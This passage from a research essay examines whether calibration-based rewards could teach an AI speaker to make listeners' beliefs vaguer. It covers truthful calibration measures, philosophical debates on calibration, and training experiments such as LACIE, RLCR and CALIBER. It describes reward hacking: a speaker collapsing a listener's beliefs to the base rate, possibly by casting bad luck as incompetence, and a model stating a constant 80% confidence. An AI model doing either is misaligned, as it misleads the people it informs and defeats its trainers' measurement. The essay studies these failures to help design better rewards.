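Suppose a speaker's reward is the fall in one of these measures. By the theorem, if the speaker persuades the listener to give every claim the listener's own average belief, the reward is never negative, however many claims there are and however they turn out. The reward will usually be positive if the listener's beliefs were too high in some groups of claims and too low in others, which tends to happen by chance alone. The speaker in the earlier example used this method when it merged beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 without knowing the base rate or whether any claim was true.

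### Measures that reward honesty

A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. The term comes from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024). A measure that is always zero is also truthful, so a useful measure must also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error goes to zero as the number of claims grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error doesn't. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because someone who gives fair coins a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 however many coins they see.

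Haghtalab and colleagues found that the existing calibration measures they examined were all far from truthful when a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In their example, events come in blocks of three: a coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and an event that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and has some calibration error because the flips rarely come out exactly even. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the flip, but after heads it says 50% for the impossible event, and after tails it says 50% for the certain one. By withholding something it knows for sure, it ensures that exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true, so it appears perfectly calibrated.

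One remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster doesn't know which of its past errors will count, so it gains little by making later forecasts that cancel them out. If it reports its true beliefs, its expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest it could achieve.

Another way to measure miscalibration is by the harm it does to people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) studied one such measure, the largest regret that any of these people could have, and found that it gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty. They also proved that a complete measure that limits everyone's regret can't be truthful in general, though it can come close if a little random noise affects the true probabilities.

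*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026), by Gokul, Hu and colleagues, proves that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful when forecasts are made one after another. Suppose each of the first $n$ events has a 50% chance of happening, like a coin flip, and the next $n$ are certain to happen. With probability $2^{-n}$, none of the first $n$ events happens. An honest forecaster has then given $n$ forecasts of 50% for events that never happened. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the certain events ends up perfectly calibrated, because half of the $2n$ events happened. Such incentives to misreport are extremely rare, however, and Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are very nearly truthful, partly by adding the squared error of each forecast with a small weight.

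### The averaged two-bin error

When the forecaster has to give all the probabilities before seeing any outcome, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB):

$$\text{ATB}(r,y)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t<u}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge u}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the forecast for claim $t$, and $u$ is a boundary chosen at random between 0 and 1. The boundary splits the claims into two bins, one with low forecasts and one with high forecasts. In each bin, we add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and square the total. We then add the two squares, divide by $T^2$ and average over all possible boundaries.

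To see why ATB is truthful, fix a boundary. The total error in a bin comes partly from the forecasts, which contribute the sum of $r_t - p_t$, and partly from luck. For independent outcomes, the variance of the luck is the sum of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over the bin. Each claim is in exactly one bin, so luck contributes the same total however the forecaster's choices divide up the claims:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ATB}(r,y)] = \text{ATB}(r,p) + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$$

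The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is never negative and is zero for honest forecasts. REL lacks this property because it divides each group's squared total by the group's size, so a forecaster can shrink the contribution of luck by making groups larger.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two claims whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. In the table, an informed listener believes these probabilities, and an averaged listener gives both claims 50%.

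| Which claims turn out true | Chance | ECE, informed | ECE, averaged | ATB, informed | ATB, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Only the likelier one | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the less likely one | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The averaged listener's ECE is never higher than the informed listener's, and its expected value is half as large. Under ATB the two listeners tie, so a speaker would no longer gain by making the informed listener vague, but it wouldn't lose either.

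ATB does favour the informed listener slightly if we draw the claims at random from a larger population and the vague listener knows only that population's base rate. Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is then the expected Brier score divided by $T$. An informed listener has an expected Brier score of $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, and a listener who always believes the base rate $m$ has $m(1-m)$. Since $m$ is the average of $p$, the difference in expected ATB is

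$$\frac{m(1-m)-\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{T}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]-m^2}{T}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{T}$$

$\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the informed listener's resolution, so ATB counts resolution but divides it by the number of claims. If a listener gives 1,000 claims a 60% chance each and half of them are true, correcting the 60% to 50% reduces the expected ATB by 0.01. Teaching the listener to sort the claims into groups that are 95% and 5% true reduces it by a further 0.2025/1,000, or about 0.0002, which is about a fiftieth as much. Under the Brier score, the correction would reduce the expected score by 0.01 and the teaching would reduce it by 0.2025, about twenty times as much.

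Scoring the claims in smaller batches would help, but with only one claim in each batch, ATB is the Brier score, which doesn't measure calibration specifically. Multiplying ATB by $T$ wouldn't help, because it would magnify both rewards equally.

A speaker can avoid even the small penalty of $\operatorname{Var}(p)/T$, which arises only because the average true probability in a batch differs a little from the long-run base rate. If the speaker knows the batch's average, it can tell the listener to use that number for every claim. The listener's expected ATB is then as low as if it knew each probability, which is why the two listeners in the table tie.

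A different truthful measure might penalise vagueness more, but truthfulness doesn't guarantee it. Lu and colleagues prove that under any truthful measure for batches, a more informative calibrated forecaster never has a higher expected error than a less informative one, but the two can tie. They also tested truthful measures on image classifiers. Over 40 training runs of one classifier, the usual measures could make the more accurate versions look worse calibrated, depending on the number of bins, while the truthful measures consistently gave those versions lower errors. But they had first adjusted the classifiers to be nearly calibrated, and they warn that their guarantee may fail for language models that further training has left badly calibrated.

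### From a forecaster's reports to a listener's beliefs

All these theorems concern forecasts that someone states and a trainer scores. The averaging inequality is the easiest to apply to a listener, because it holds for any list of probabilities, whoever believes them. We only have to assume that the speaker can move the listener all the way to the average. Moving them only part of the way can make their calibration worse. If a calibrated listener at 80% and 20% moves halfway towards 50%, they end up at 65% and 35%, and REL rises from 0 to 0.0225. A speaker that began making the listener's beliefs gradually vaguer might therefore get less reward and stop learning to do this. But it could also persuade the listener that a few claims from each group are 50% likely. If it picks equally many from both groups without regard to their truth, those claims form a new group that is about 50% true,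 and the listener stays calibrated at every step.

The truthfulness theorems need more assumptions to apply here. The listener's starting error is fixed before the speaker talks, so the speaker maximises its reward by minimising the listener's final error. If the speaker knows the true probabilities and can give the listener any beliefs, then under a truthful measure it can do no better than to give them the true probabilities. The speaker can give any beliefs to a listener who takes every number at face value, like the trusting receiver in Jain and Perchet's model. It can also do so with a listener who exaggerates what they hear, if it learns to allow for the exaggeration. In that case, the measure rewards wording that leaves the listener with the right belief, even if the wording itself is too cautious.

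The proof for ATB also requires the outcomes to be independent of each other and of what the speaker says. Ten claims about the same election are not independent, since one surprise can determine whether all of them are true. And if a speaker's advice affects whether a patient recovers, the speaker can influence the outcome as well as the listener's belief.

Foster and Vohra's theorem requires a speaker that learns the outcomes along the way and a listener who believes each randomised forecast. A chatbot that discusses a question once and never learns the answer can't use their method. With a listener who keeps coming back, a speaker could stay calibrated without knowing anything, but Jain and Perchet show that knowledge can still help it. An informed speaker has a wider choice of calibrated forecasts and can pick those that best serve its other aims.

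## Philosophical arguments about calibration as a goal for belief

Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony both tried to explain in terms of frequencies what makes a probability successful, which comes close to saying that beliefs only have to match frequencies. If that were true, a speaker who made a listener's beliefs vaguer would do the listener no harm. Their critics think that a belief succeeds by being close to the truth about its own claim, and that calibration matters only because it is connected to this closeness.

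### Calibration as success

In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) distinguishes whether an opinion is reasonable from whether it is vindicated. Similarly, a decision to see a play is reasonable if the reviews were good, and vindicated if the performance is good too. A single dry day neither vindicates nor refutes a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, but a year of forecasts can succeed or fail, and van Fraassen measures their success by calibration.

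For someone's probabilities to be reasonable, calibration must therefore at least be possible. A person is "potentially calibrated" if we can imagine adding more and more cases, to which the person would give the same probabilities, so that the frequencies come as close as we like to those probabilities. Van Fraassen proves that people are potentially calibrated exactly when their probabilities obey the laws of probability.

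Someone whose forecasts break the laws of probability cannot be perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone gives each day a 20% chance of rain all day, a 30% chance of dry weather all day, and a 60% chance of one or the other. In any series of days, the frequencies of the first two outcomes add up to the frequency of the third. But 60% is 10 percentage points more than the sum of 20% and 30%, so at least one of the three forecasts must differ from the actual frequency by more than 3 points, whatever the weather.

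The theorem answers the old objection that someone who treats probabilities as frequencies can use a sound frequency for each question and still contradict themselves. In van Fraassen's example, someone in Toronto takes the chance of precipitation from an almanac, which gives one day in five. They then look out at a cold, overcast December sky and put the chance of snow at one in three, so they now think snow is more likely than precipitation of any kind.

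Shimony presented similar results in a 1978 lecture and published a derivation in 1988. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) groups the two philosophers together because both tie degrees of belief to estimates of relative frequency. If my probability for a claim is my estimate of how often claims like it are true, my probabilities have to add up the way frequencies do.

These arguments support the laws of probability, but they give little support to rewarding a speaker for a listener's calibration. Someone who gives 50% to each of a hundred unrelated claims is potentially calibrated, and so is someone who gives 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of beliefs. Van Fraassen describes informativeness and calibration as aims in tension, and warns that using the same reference class for every question "would rob our judgments of all informative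 content".

### Seidenfeld's case against calibration

Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that calibration does not give a good reason to judge one set of forecasts more reliable than another, either in the long run or in the short run. His reasons differ for the two cases.

Every forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns the outcomes along the way is almost certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. They expect any gap between their forecasts and the frequencies to be due to chance and to average out. Two forecasters who disagree every day can both be almost certain of this, so it gives neither of them a reason to prefer their own opinions. Foster and Vohra later proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can actually be calibrated, which made calibration look like an even weaker standard.

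In the short run, a calibration score is improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe. For the two claims whose true chances were 25% and 75%, for example, saying 50% for both halved the expected ECE. Seidenfeld describes this as a temptation to use the more predictable frequency of a larger class instead of the frequency of the directly relevant one. The speaker who gave every drug claim the average for drug claims made the same substitution in a listener's beliefs.

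Seidenfeld also warns against correcting people on the basis of a calibration survey without considering how its questions are connected. If someone gives an 80% chance to each of ten claims about the same election and all ten turn out false, this looks like severe overconfidence but may reflect a single surprise. *The calibration question* (1984) similarly argues that people can reasonably put some of their own bad results down to luck, but have to weigh this against the possibility that they knew less than they thought. A speaker who wants a listener to doubt themselves could exploit this uncertainty by presenting the listener's bad luck as incompetence.

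### Accuracy claim by claim

Joyce instead treats a probability as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate is better the closer it is to that value. He therefore requires any measure of accuracy to be truth-directed, meaning that a person's score must improve if some of their probabilities move closer to the truth and none moves away.

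Calibration fails this requirement. Joyce pointed out in 1998 that someone who gives 50% to a claim and 50% to its negation is certain to be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the two is true. If the claim is true, giving it 60% and its negation 40% would be closer to the truth for both, but miscalibrated.

We can measure how close a belief is to the truth without looking at any other belief, whereas calibration depends on the whole set. A listener's calibration can therefore improve because one belief became less accurate. Suppose a listener gives 80% to nine claims, seven of which are true, and 95% to a tenth claim, which is also true. If a speaker persuades the listener to lower the tenth to 80%, the listener becomes perfectly calibrated, since eight of the ten claims at 80% are true, but the only belief that changed has moved away from the truth.

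Errors can also cancel across questions of different kinds. In van Fraassen's example, a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days, giving a 30% chance of rain, a 50% chance of rain or snow, and a 30% chance of rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on 10 others. Of the 200 claims at 30%, 60 are true, and of the 100 claims at 50%, 50 are true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster rated rain, snow or hail as less likely than rain or snow, which is impossible because adding hail can't lower the chance. Van Fraassen responds by requiring calibration separately for each type of claim. This catches the mistake but, as the drug and diet claims showed, wouldn't stop a speaker from moving every belief of a given type to the average.

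Joyce can also explain why beliefs should obey the laws of probability, which was van Fraassen's aim. Suppose someone gives rain an 80% chance and no rain a 40% chance. Their squared errors add up to 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it doesn't. If they had said 70% and 30%, the totals would have been 0.18 and 0.98, both lower. Joyce proves that, under broad conditions on the measure of accuracy, any beliefs that break the laws have an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate whatever happens. Defending the laws of probability therefore doesn't require treating calibration as the goal.

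Joyce still regards calibration as one component of accuracy. Another is refinement, which is how well grouping propositions by a person's confidence in them separates truths from falsehoods. He thinks neither is good without qualification. Someone who is certain of every falsehood and certain that every truth is false has perfect refinement, because each group is purely true or purely false, even though their beliefs are as inaccurate as possible. Joyce values the Brier score partly because it balances the two components.

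### Can calibration help to justify the Brier score?

Joyce's approach needs a reason to choose one measure of accuracy over another, because not every truth-directed measure supports the laws of probability. Levinstein's *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017) gives the example of an urn that holds a red, a green and a white ball. Alice gives each colour a one-third chance of being drawn, and Bob gives each colour no chance at all. If we add up the plain distances from the truth, so that a lower score is better, Bob scores 1 and Alice scores 4/3. Bob therefore does better whichever ball is drawn, even though he has ruled out every possibility. With squared distances, Alice does better, scoring 2/3 to Bob's 1.

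Richard Pettigrew, in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, uses calibration to rule out measures that favour Bob. For any set of beliefs $c$, let $c^*$ be its "well-calibrated counterpart", in which the share of true claims in each group replaces the number the person gave. Let $v$ be the beliefs of someone who knows everything. Pettigrew requires the distance $D$ between beliefs to satisfy

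$$D(v,c)=\alpha\,D(c^*,c)+\beta\,D(v,c^*)$$

for some positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Inaccuracy is then a weighted sum of miscalibration and whatever inaccuracy would remain after recalibration. Alice's beliefs are the well-calibrated counterpart of Bob's, so she must come out ahead. Together with four less contentious axioms, the requirement leaves only strictly proper scores, and one further axiom singles out the Brier score.

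The second term, which for the Brier score is refinement, penalises vagueness, so Pettigrew isn't recommending it. The dispute is over whether calibration should be among the axioms at all.

One of Levinstein's three objections is that the well-calibrated counterpart is often a strange thing to compare someone with. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 days chances of rain very close to 60%, no two of them the same, and it rains on exactly 60% of the days. Each forecast is its own group, so the counterpart gives 100% to the days when it rained and 0% to the rest. The forecaster therefore counts as badly miscalibrated despite seeming nearly calibrated. In another example, a person gives 70% to every claim in two equally large sets, one about Bristol's weather and one about toadstools. If 90% of the weather claims and 50% of the toadstool claims are true, the person is unreliable on both subjects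 but perfectly calibrated overall, because 70% of all the claims are true.

Another objection is that calibration makes the assessment of one belief depend on unrelated beliefs. Pettigrew himself says that we should assess a person's probabilities one at a time and add up the results, rather than assess them as a whole. Levinstein argues that this conflicts with an axiom under which a person's belief about toadstools can change the benchmark for their belief about rain.

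Levinstein's remaining objection starts from Pettigrew's view that accuracy is the only fundamental value of beliefs. That view rules out valuing calibration for itself, so an accuracy theorist should derive calibration's connection with accuracy rather than assume it. Levinstein accepts that the connection is important, and DeGroot and Fienberg had already shown that additive, continuous, strictly proper scores split into calibration and refinement. Levinstein's position seems stronger for anyone designing a reward, because a trainer who scores accuracy with a proper score already penalises miscalibration to the right extent.

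### The Calibration Test

In *Consequences of Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew (2023) return to the problem with a weaker assumption from Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey considers someone who will always think the same way about yellow toadstools. He says it is generally best for this person's degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome to equal the proportion that are.

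Williams and Pettigrew turn this into the Calibration Test. For any set of claims, the test compares people who each give every claim the same probability. A measure of accuracy passes if the most accurate of these people is always the one whose probability equals the share of true claims. They prove that a continuous measure that adds up a score for each claim passes if and only if it is strictly proper.

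The central step is short. Suppose $t$ of $n$ claims are true, and let $s(1,q)$ and $s(0,q)$ be the costs of giving probability $q$ to a true claim and to a false one. The average cost is

$$\frac{t}{n}\,s(1,q)+\Big(1-\frac{t}{n}\Big)s(0,q)$$

This average is also the expected penalty for saying $q$ about a single claim whose chance of being true is $t/n$. If the average is always lowest at $q=t/n$, then stating the true chance is best whenever that chance is a rational number, and continuity extends the result to irrational chances.

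The test avoids Joyce's objection because it compares 50% and 50% only with pairs such as 60% and 60%, never with 60% and 40%. It also avoids Levinstein's complaint about unrelated beliefs, since the benchmark $t/n$ depends on the claims and the facts but not on the person's other beliefs. Finally, the test relies on a single standard of value, whereas Pettigrew's earlier axiom seemed to need two.

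Williams and Pettigrew also sketch a general version, in which a person divides the claims into groups and resolves to be equally confident in every claim within a group. The best beliefs they can then have match the share of true claims in each group, which means the base rate if there is only one group and perfect knowledge if each claim has its own. Perfect calibration is therefore the best a person can do given the distinctions they draw, but those distinctions may be poor. Williams and Pettigrew note that someone who put a logical truth and a contradiction in the same group could never be perfectly accurate.

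A speaker who makes a listener vague changes which claims the listener groups together. The listener now treats every claim alike, and their beliefs are the best available to someone who does that. If the speaker has done harm, it was by persuading the listener to group the claims this way.

### Has the vague listener been deceived?

Gabriel and colleagues describe deception as aiming to create a false belief, and Sahbane and colleagues used a definition that depends partly on whether the listener's belief is false. On accounts like these, the speaker doesn't seem to have deceived the listener who now gives every claim a 50% chance, because a probability of 50% for a single claim isn't true or false. The listener's general belief that about half of the claims are true is also correct.

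The listener may still have been deceived about their own abilities. In our example, the speaker persuaded the listener that they couldn't judge claims of this kind. In fact the listener could, since 80% of the claims they gave a probability of 0.9 were true, compared with only 20% of those they gave 0.1. The speaker could create the same false belief without saying anything untrue, for instance by telling many true stories about experts who got such claims wrong.

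But the speaker might not need to create any false belief. It could keep returning to the base rate until the listener stopped thinking about the individual claims. The listener would then lose the distinction between them without having any view about their own abilities. A legitimacy criterion that prohibited only false beliefs would allow this.

We can argue that the listener has lost something without calling it deception. When beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 all become 0.5, 80 of the 100 beliefs move away from the truth by 0.4 and the other 20 move towards it by the same amount. The average distance from the truth rises from 0.26 to 0.50. Truth-directedness alone can't settle whether this is worse overall, because some beliefs improved, but it is worse by both the Brier score and plain distance. The belief misalignment measure of Abdulhai and colleagues uses plain distance, so it would also register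 the change.

We could instead widen the definition of deception to include causing someone to give up a true belief. That would cover the case of the vague listener, but unless we added a condition about intent, it would also cover a speaker who honestly reports a study that casts doubt on something true.

### When vague belief is the right belief

Making beliefs vaguer sometimes improves them. Suppose a listener uses a horoscope to assign each claim a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and half of the claims in each group are true. Moving every belief to 0.5 improves the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.25, and it loses no information because the horoscope did not separate true claims from false ones. This fits Ramsey's view as Williams and Pettigrew develop it, in which one reason to treat claims alike is having no reason to treat them differently.

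Weak evidence is a harder case. If the groups are 55% and 45% true, the listener starts with a Brier score of 0.37. Making the listener vague improves it to 0.25, and teaching them to say 0.55 and 0.45 would improve it to 0.2475, so vagueness achieves about 98% of the possible gain. The listener still loses a real distinction, but a speaker could reasonably decide that it is too small to be worth explaining. Whether the speaker has harmed the listener depends on whether we compare the result with the listener's original beliefs or with the best beliefs the speaker could have given them.

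The defence also needs a way to tell whether the old distinctions had any support, which the score on one set of claims may not show. In van Fraassen's terms, a lucky guess can be vindicated without having been reasonable. With only five claims in each group, a person guessing at random on even-odds claims has about a 3.5% chance of getting at least four true claims in the high group and at most one in the low group. Persuading that person to be vague would then look like a loss, even though they knew nothing about the claims. With 50 claims in each group, luck would almost never produce groups that were 80% and 20% true. New claims are a better test, because the difference between the groups will persist only if it came from more than luck.

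Asking the listener for their reasons is a less reliable test. Van Fraassen mentions chicken sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but often can't explain how. If a speaker talked people out of every distinction they couldn't defend, a good chicken sexer would end up giving every chick a 50% chance of being male.

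## Training experiments with language models

Algebra can't settle whether an AI would learn to make people's beliefs vague, because a model learns only from what it tries in training and may not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Researchers have trained language models with rewards based on a listener's beliefs, and the listeners got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers had told these listeners to ignore what they already knew, so the listeners had no knowledge to lose. Other experiments base the reward on the model's own stated confidence. Most of these models improved in both calibration and discrimination, but one learned to state about 80% confidence for every question.

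### Rewarding a reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts, so their definition concerns the reader's beliefs rather than the model's.

Training starts from trivia questions with known answers. Another model turns each question into a request for a paragraph on its topic, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, writes the paragraph. A reader then sees the original question and the paragraph and divides 100% among the possible answers. The reward is a strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. It is −0.22 if the reader gives that answer 80% and −1.61 if the reader gives it 20%.

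The model first had to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from it on each topic, and a second model merged them into a summary. The summary's stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim appeared in the paragraphs. If 90% of them named one musical group and 5% named another, the summary would report roughly those chances. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, then applied reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward. Two language models stood in for human readers, who would have been too expensive at this stage. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability.

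Band and colleagues compared the calibrated model with a version of Llama trained only to include the right answer. On trivia questions, both simulated and human readers of the calibrated model had a much lower ECE, and their top answers were right at least as often. For simulated readers, the advantage also held on science and biomedical questions. Readers of the small calibrated model were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 answered far more of the questions correctly.

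Band and colleagues warn that a model whose confidences all collapsed to its average accuracy would have zero expected calibration error (ECE). They therefore plotted readers' confidence against their accuracy. A collapsed model would appear as a single point, but the points for their model covered a wide range of confidences and stayed close to the diagonal. This is good evidence that training didn't make readers' forecasts vague, because calibrated forecasts that vary must have some resolution.

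The model did become vaguer in another way. In a separate test, models wrote short biographies, and a grader split each one into claims and checked them. After fine-tuning on the summaries alone, Llama made a higher share of true claims than the version trained to be factual. Band and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to make less "precise" claims that are still correct. For example, writing that someone won several awards is less likely to be wrong than naming one award and its year. A speaker that chooses its own claims can look more accurate by being less specific. The training reward is harder to exploit this way because the trainer picks the question, and the reader can't answer it from a paragraph without specifics.

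### Rewarding what a listener accepts

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a simpler listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B. The same model served as the listener and estimated its probability of accepting each answer. They counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above the median, 0.66.

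The researchers then compared pairs of answers to the same question. The best outcomes, ranked equally, were the listener accepting a right answer and the listener rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong answer ranked lowest. The researchers used about 14,000 of these comparisons to fine-tune Mistral-7B and two Llama 3 models, making the better answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The ranking rewards discrimination directly, because it penalises the rejection of right answers, and a speaker that hedged everything would lead the listener to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

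Across the three models, the simulated listener's AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points and its ECE fell by 7.8 points. For Mistral-7B, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. Training with the listener gave an AUROC 13.3 points higher on average, so the benefit didn't come just from giving more right answers.

Five people then judged Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47%, but almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). We calculate from these counts that people accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's. If we treat acceptance as high confidence and rejection as low, their AUROC rose from about 0.54 to 0.70, close to the simulated listener's improvement. The test was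 small, with fewer than 80 questions for each model.

The training also made the speaker less forthcoming. Mistral-7B declined to answer fewer than 1% of the test questions before training and 25% afterward, although its training data contained no refusals. The refusals were informative, because the original model had been much less accurate on those questions. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while the informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

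### Listeners with nothing to lose

Both experiments asked listeners to set aside what they already knew. Band and colleagues were interested in people who rely heavily on the model, so they told readers to ignore their background knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their simulated listener a similar instruction, but the listener had trouble following it, so they deleted the answer from the text to make the listener judge by the wording. In their test with people, they excluded questions whose answers the participants knew.

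These choices isolate the effect of the speaker's words, but they also rule out the harm a calibration reward might cause. A listener with no opinion about any claim has no resolution, so the speaker can't reduce it. The listener in the earlier example had resolution to lose because they could already tell good drug claims from bad ones. Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling experiment did measure the buyer's beliefs before the conversation, but that buyer also started without knowing the facts.

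The two methods show that a speaker can learn to inform listeners who depend on it. Testing whether a speaker would learn to erase knowledge requires listeners who already know something. A trainer could ask trivia players for their probabilities before and after the speaker talks to them, and reward the speaker for the change in their calibration.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A model that states a probability for each of its own answers faces a similar choice between telling cases apart and giving them all the same number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a widely used method for training such models, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Despite the name, it doesn't reward calibration alone. The model works through a question, gives an answer and states its confidence $c$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and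 $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$z - (c-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $c = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results and extend them to other bounded proper scores with suitable weights.

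The reward for correctness is essential. Under the Brier term alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could therefore earn that zero by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't solve the problem if the other term is a logarithmic score, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake. The reward used by Band and colleagues avoids this because it scores the probability on the true answer, regardless of what the model would have answered.

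We can also calculate how strongly RLCR favours discrimination. If the model states the true chance $p$ that each answer is right, its average reward is the average of $p^2$. If it gives the same answers but always states its average accuracy $m$, its average reward is $m^2$. The difference is the variance of $p$, which is the resolution of the confidences in the first case. So a constant confidence never maximises the reward unless all the answers are equally likely to be right.

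In the original experiments, RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary training on correctness produced an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC if it always claimed to be certain. RLCR produced an accuracy of 62%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

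The Brier score improved from 0.37 under ordinary training to 0.21 under RLCR, but most of that improvement could have come without the model's confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would score about 0.235, which is more than four-fifths of the improvement.

### A model that always says 80%

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest example of a model learning the uninformative solution. The paper compares several ways of training confidence, including a simplified version of a method called CoCA. Under this method, a model states its confidence before it starts working on a question, and the trainer compares that number with the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. This reduced a 30-billion-parameter model's ECE on maths problems from 0.137 to 0.023,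 the second-lowest of the seven versions tested. But its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.508, which is barely better than guessing.

Finlay and colleagues suspect that this model states nearly the same confidence every time. We can use their published scores to check this and estimate that confidence. If a model always states the same confidence, its ECE is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. The table compares the model's scores on four sets of questions with the scores it would get by always stating 80.5% confidence.

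| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE: actual | ECE: always 80.5% | Brier: actual | Brier: always 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 82.8% | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61.4% | 0.571 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.1% | 0.495 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 4.9% | 0.487 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

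The match is almost exact. The model had learned roughly how often it got the training problems right, and it kept outputting that number for obscure facts, where it was nearly always wrong. Testing a model on questions with a different base rate therefore reveals this kind of collapse, but it would not detect a model or speaker that had learned a separate base rate for each topic.

Finlay and colleagues describe how such a collapse can happen. In GRPO, the training method they use, the model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the differences between their rewards. All the attempts share a target for the opening confidence. If the model also states nearly the same confidence each time, the confidence rewards hardly differ, so the model learns little from them. The reward for correctness varies much more and so has more influence on training. When they trained their own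 method this way, the opening confidences soon collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The simplified CoCA uses the same target in the same position, so the same thing probably happened there.

The solution was to train the opening confidence by itself first, until it varied enough. The model then learned to state a second confidence after answering, which the trainer compared with whether that answer was right. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the second confidence had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. Plain RLCR did about as well, at 0.029 and 0.807. The simplified CoCA didn't collapse in a smaller model, where AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.681. The collapse was therefore not inevitable, but a trainer judging by ECE alone would have ranked the collapsed model above the one trained with RLCR.

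### Confidence that starts too high

A model can also fail to learn discrimination because it starts with too narrow a range of confidences. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three reasoning models before any confidence training. All three mostly stated a few high confidences, even for wrong answers, and went below 50% less than 5% of the time. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model was switching between a few confidence levels until its stated confidence matched its accuracy on average.

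Their explanation comes from how a model learns which number to say. Suppose it says number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that saying it has an expected reward of $u_i$. Let $J$ be the average expected reward over all the numbers it might say. The learning signal for that number is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

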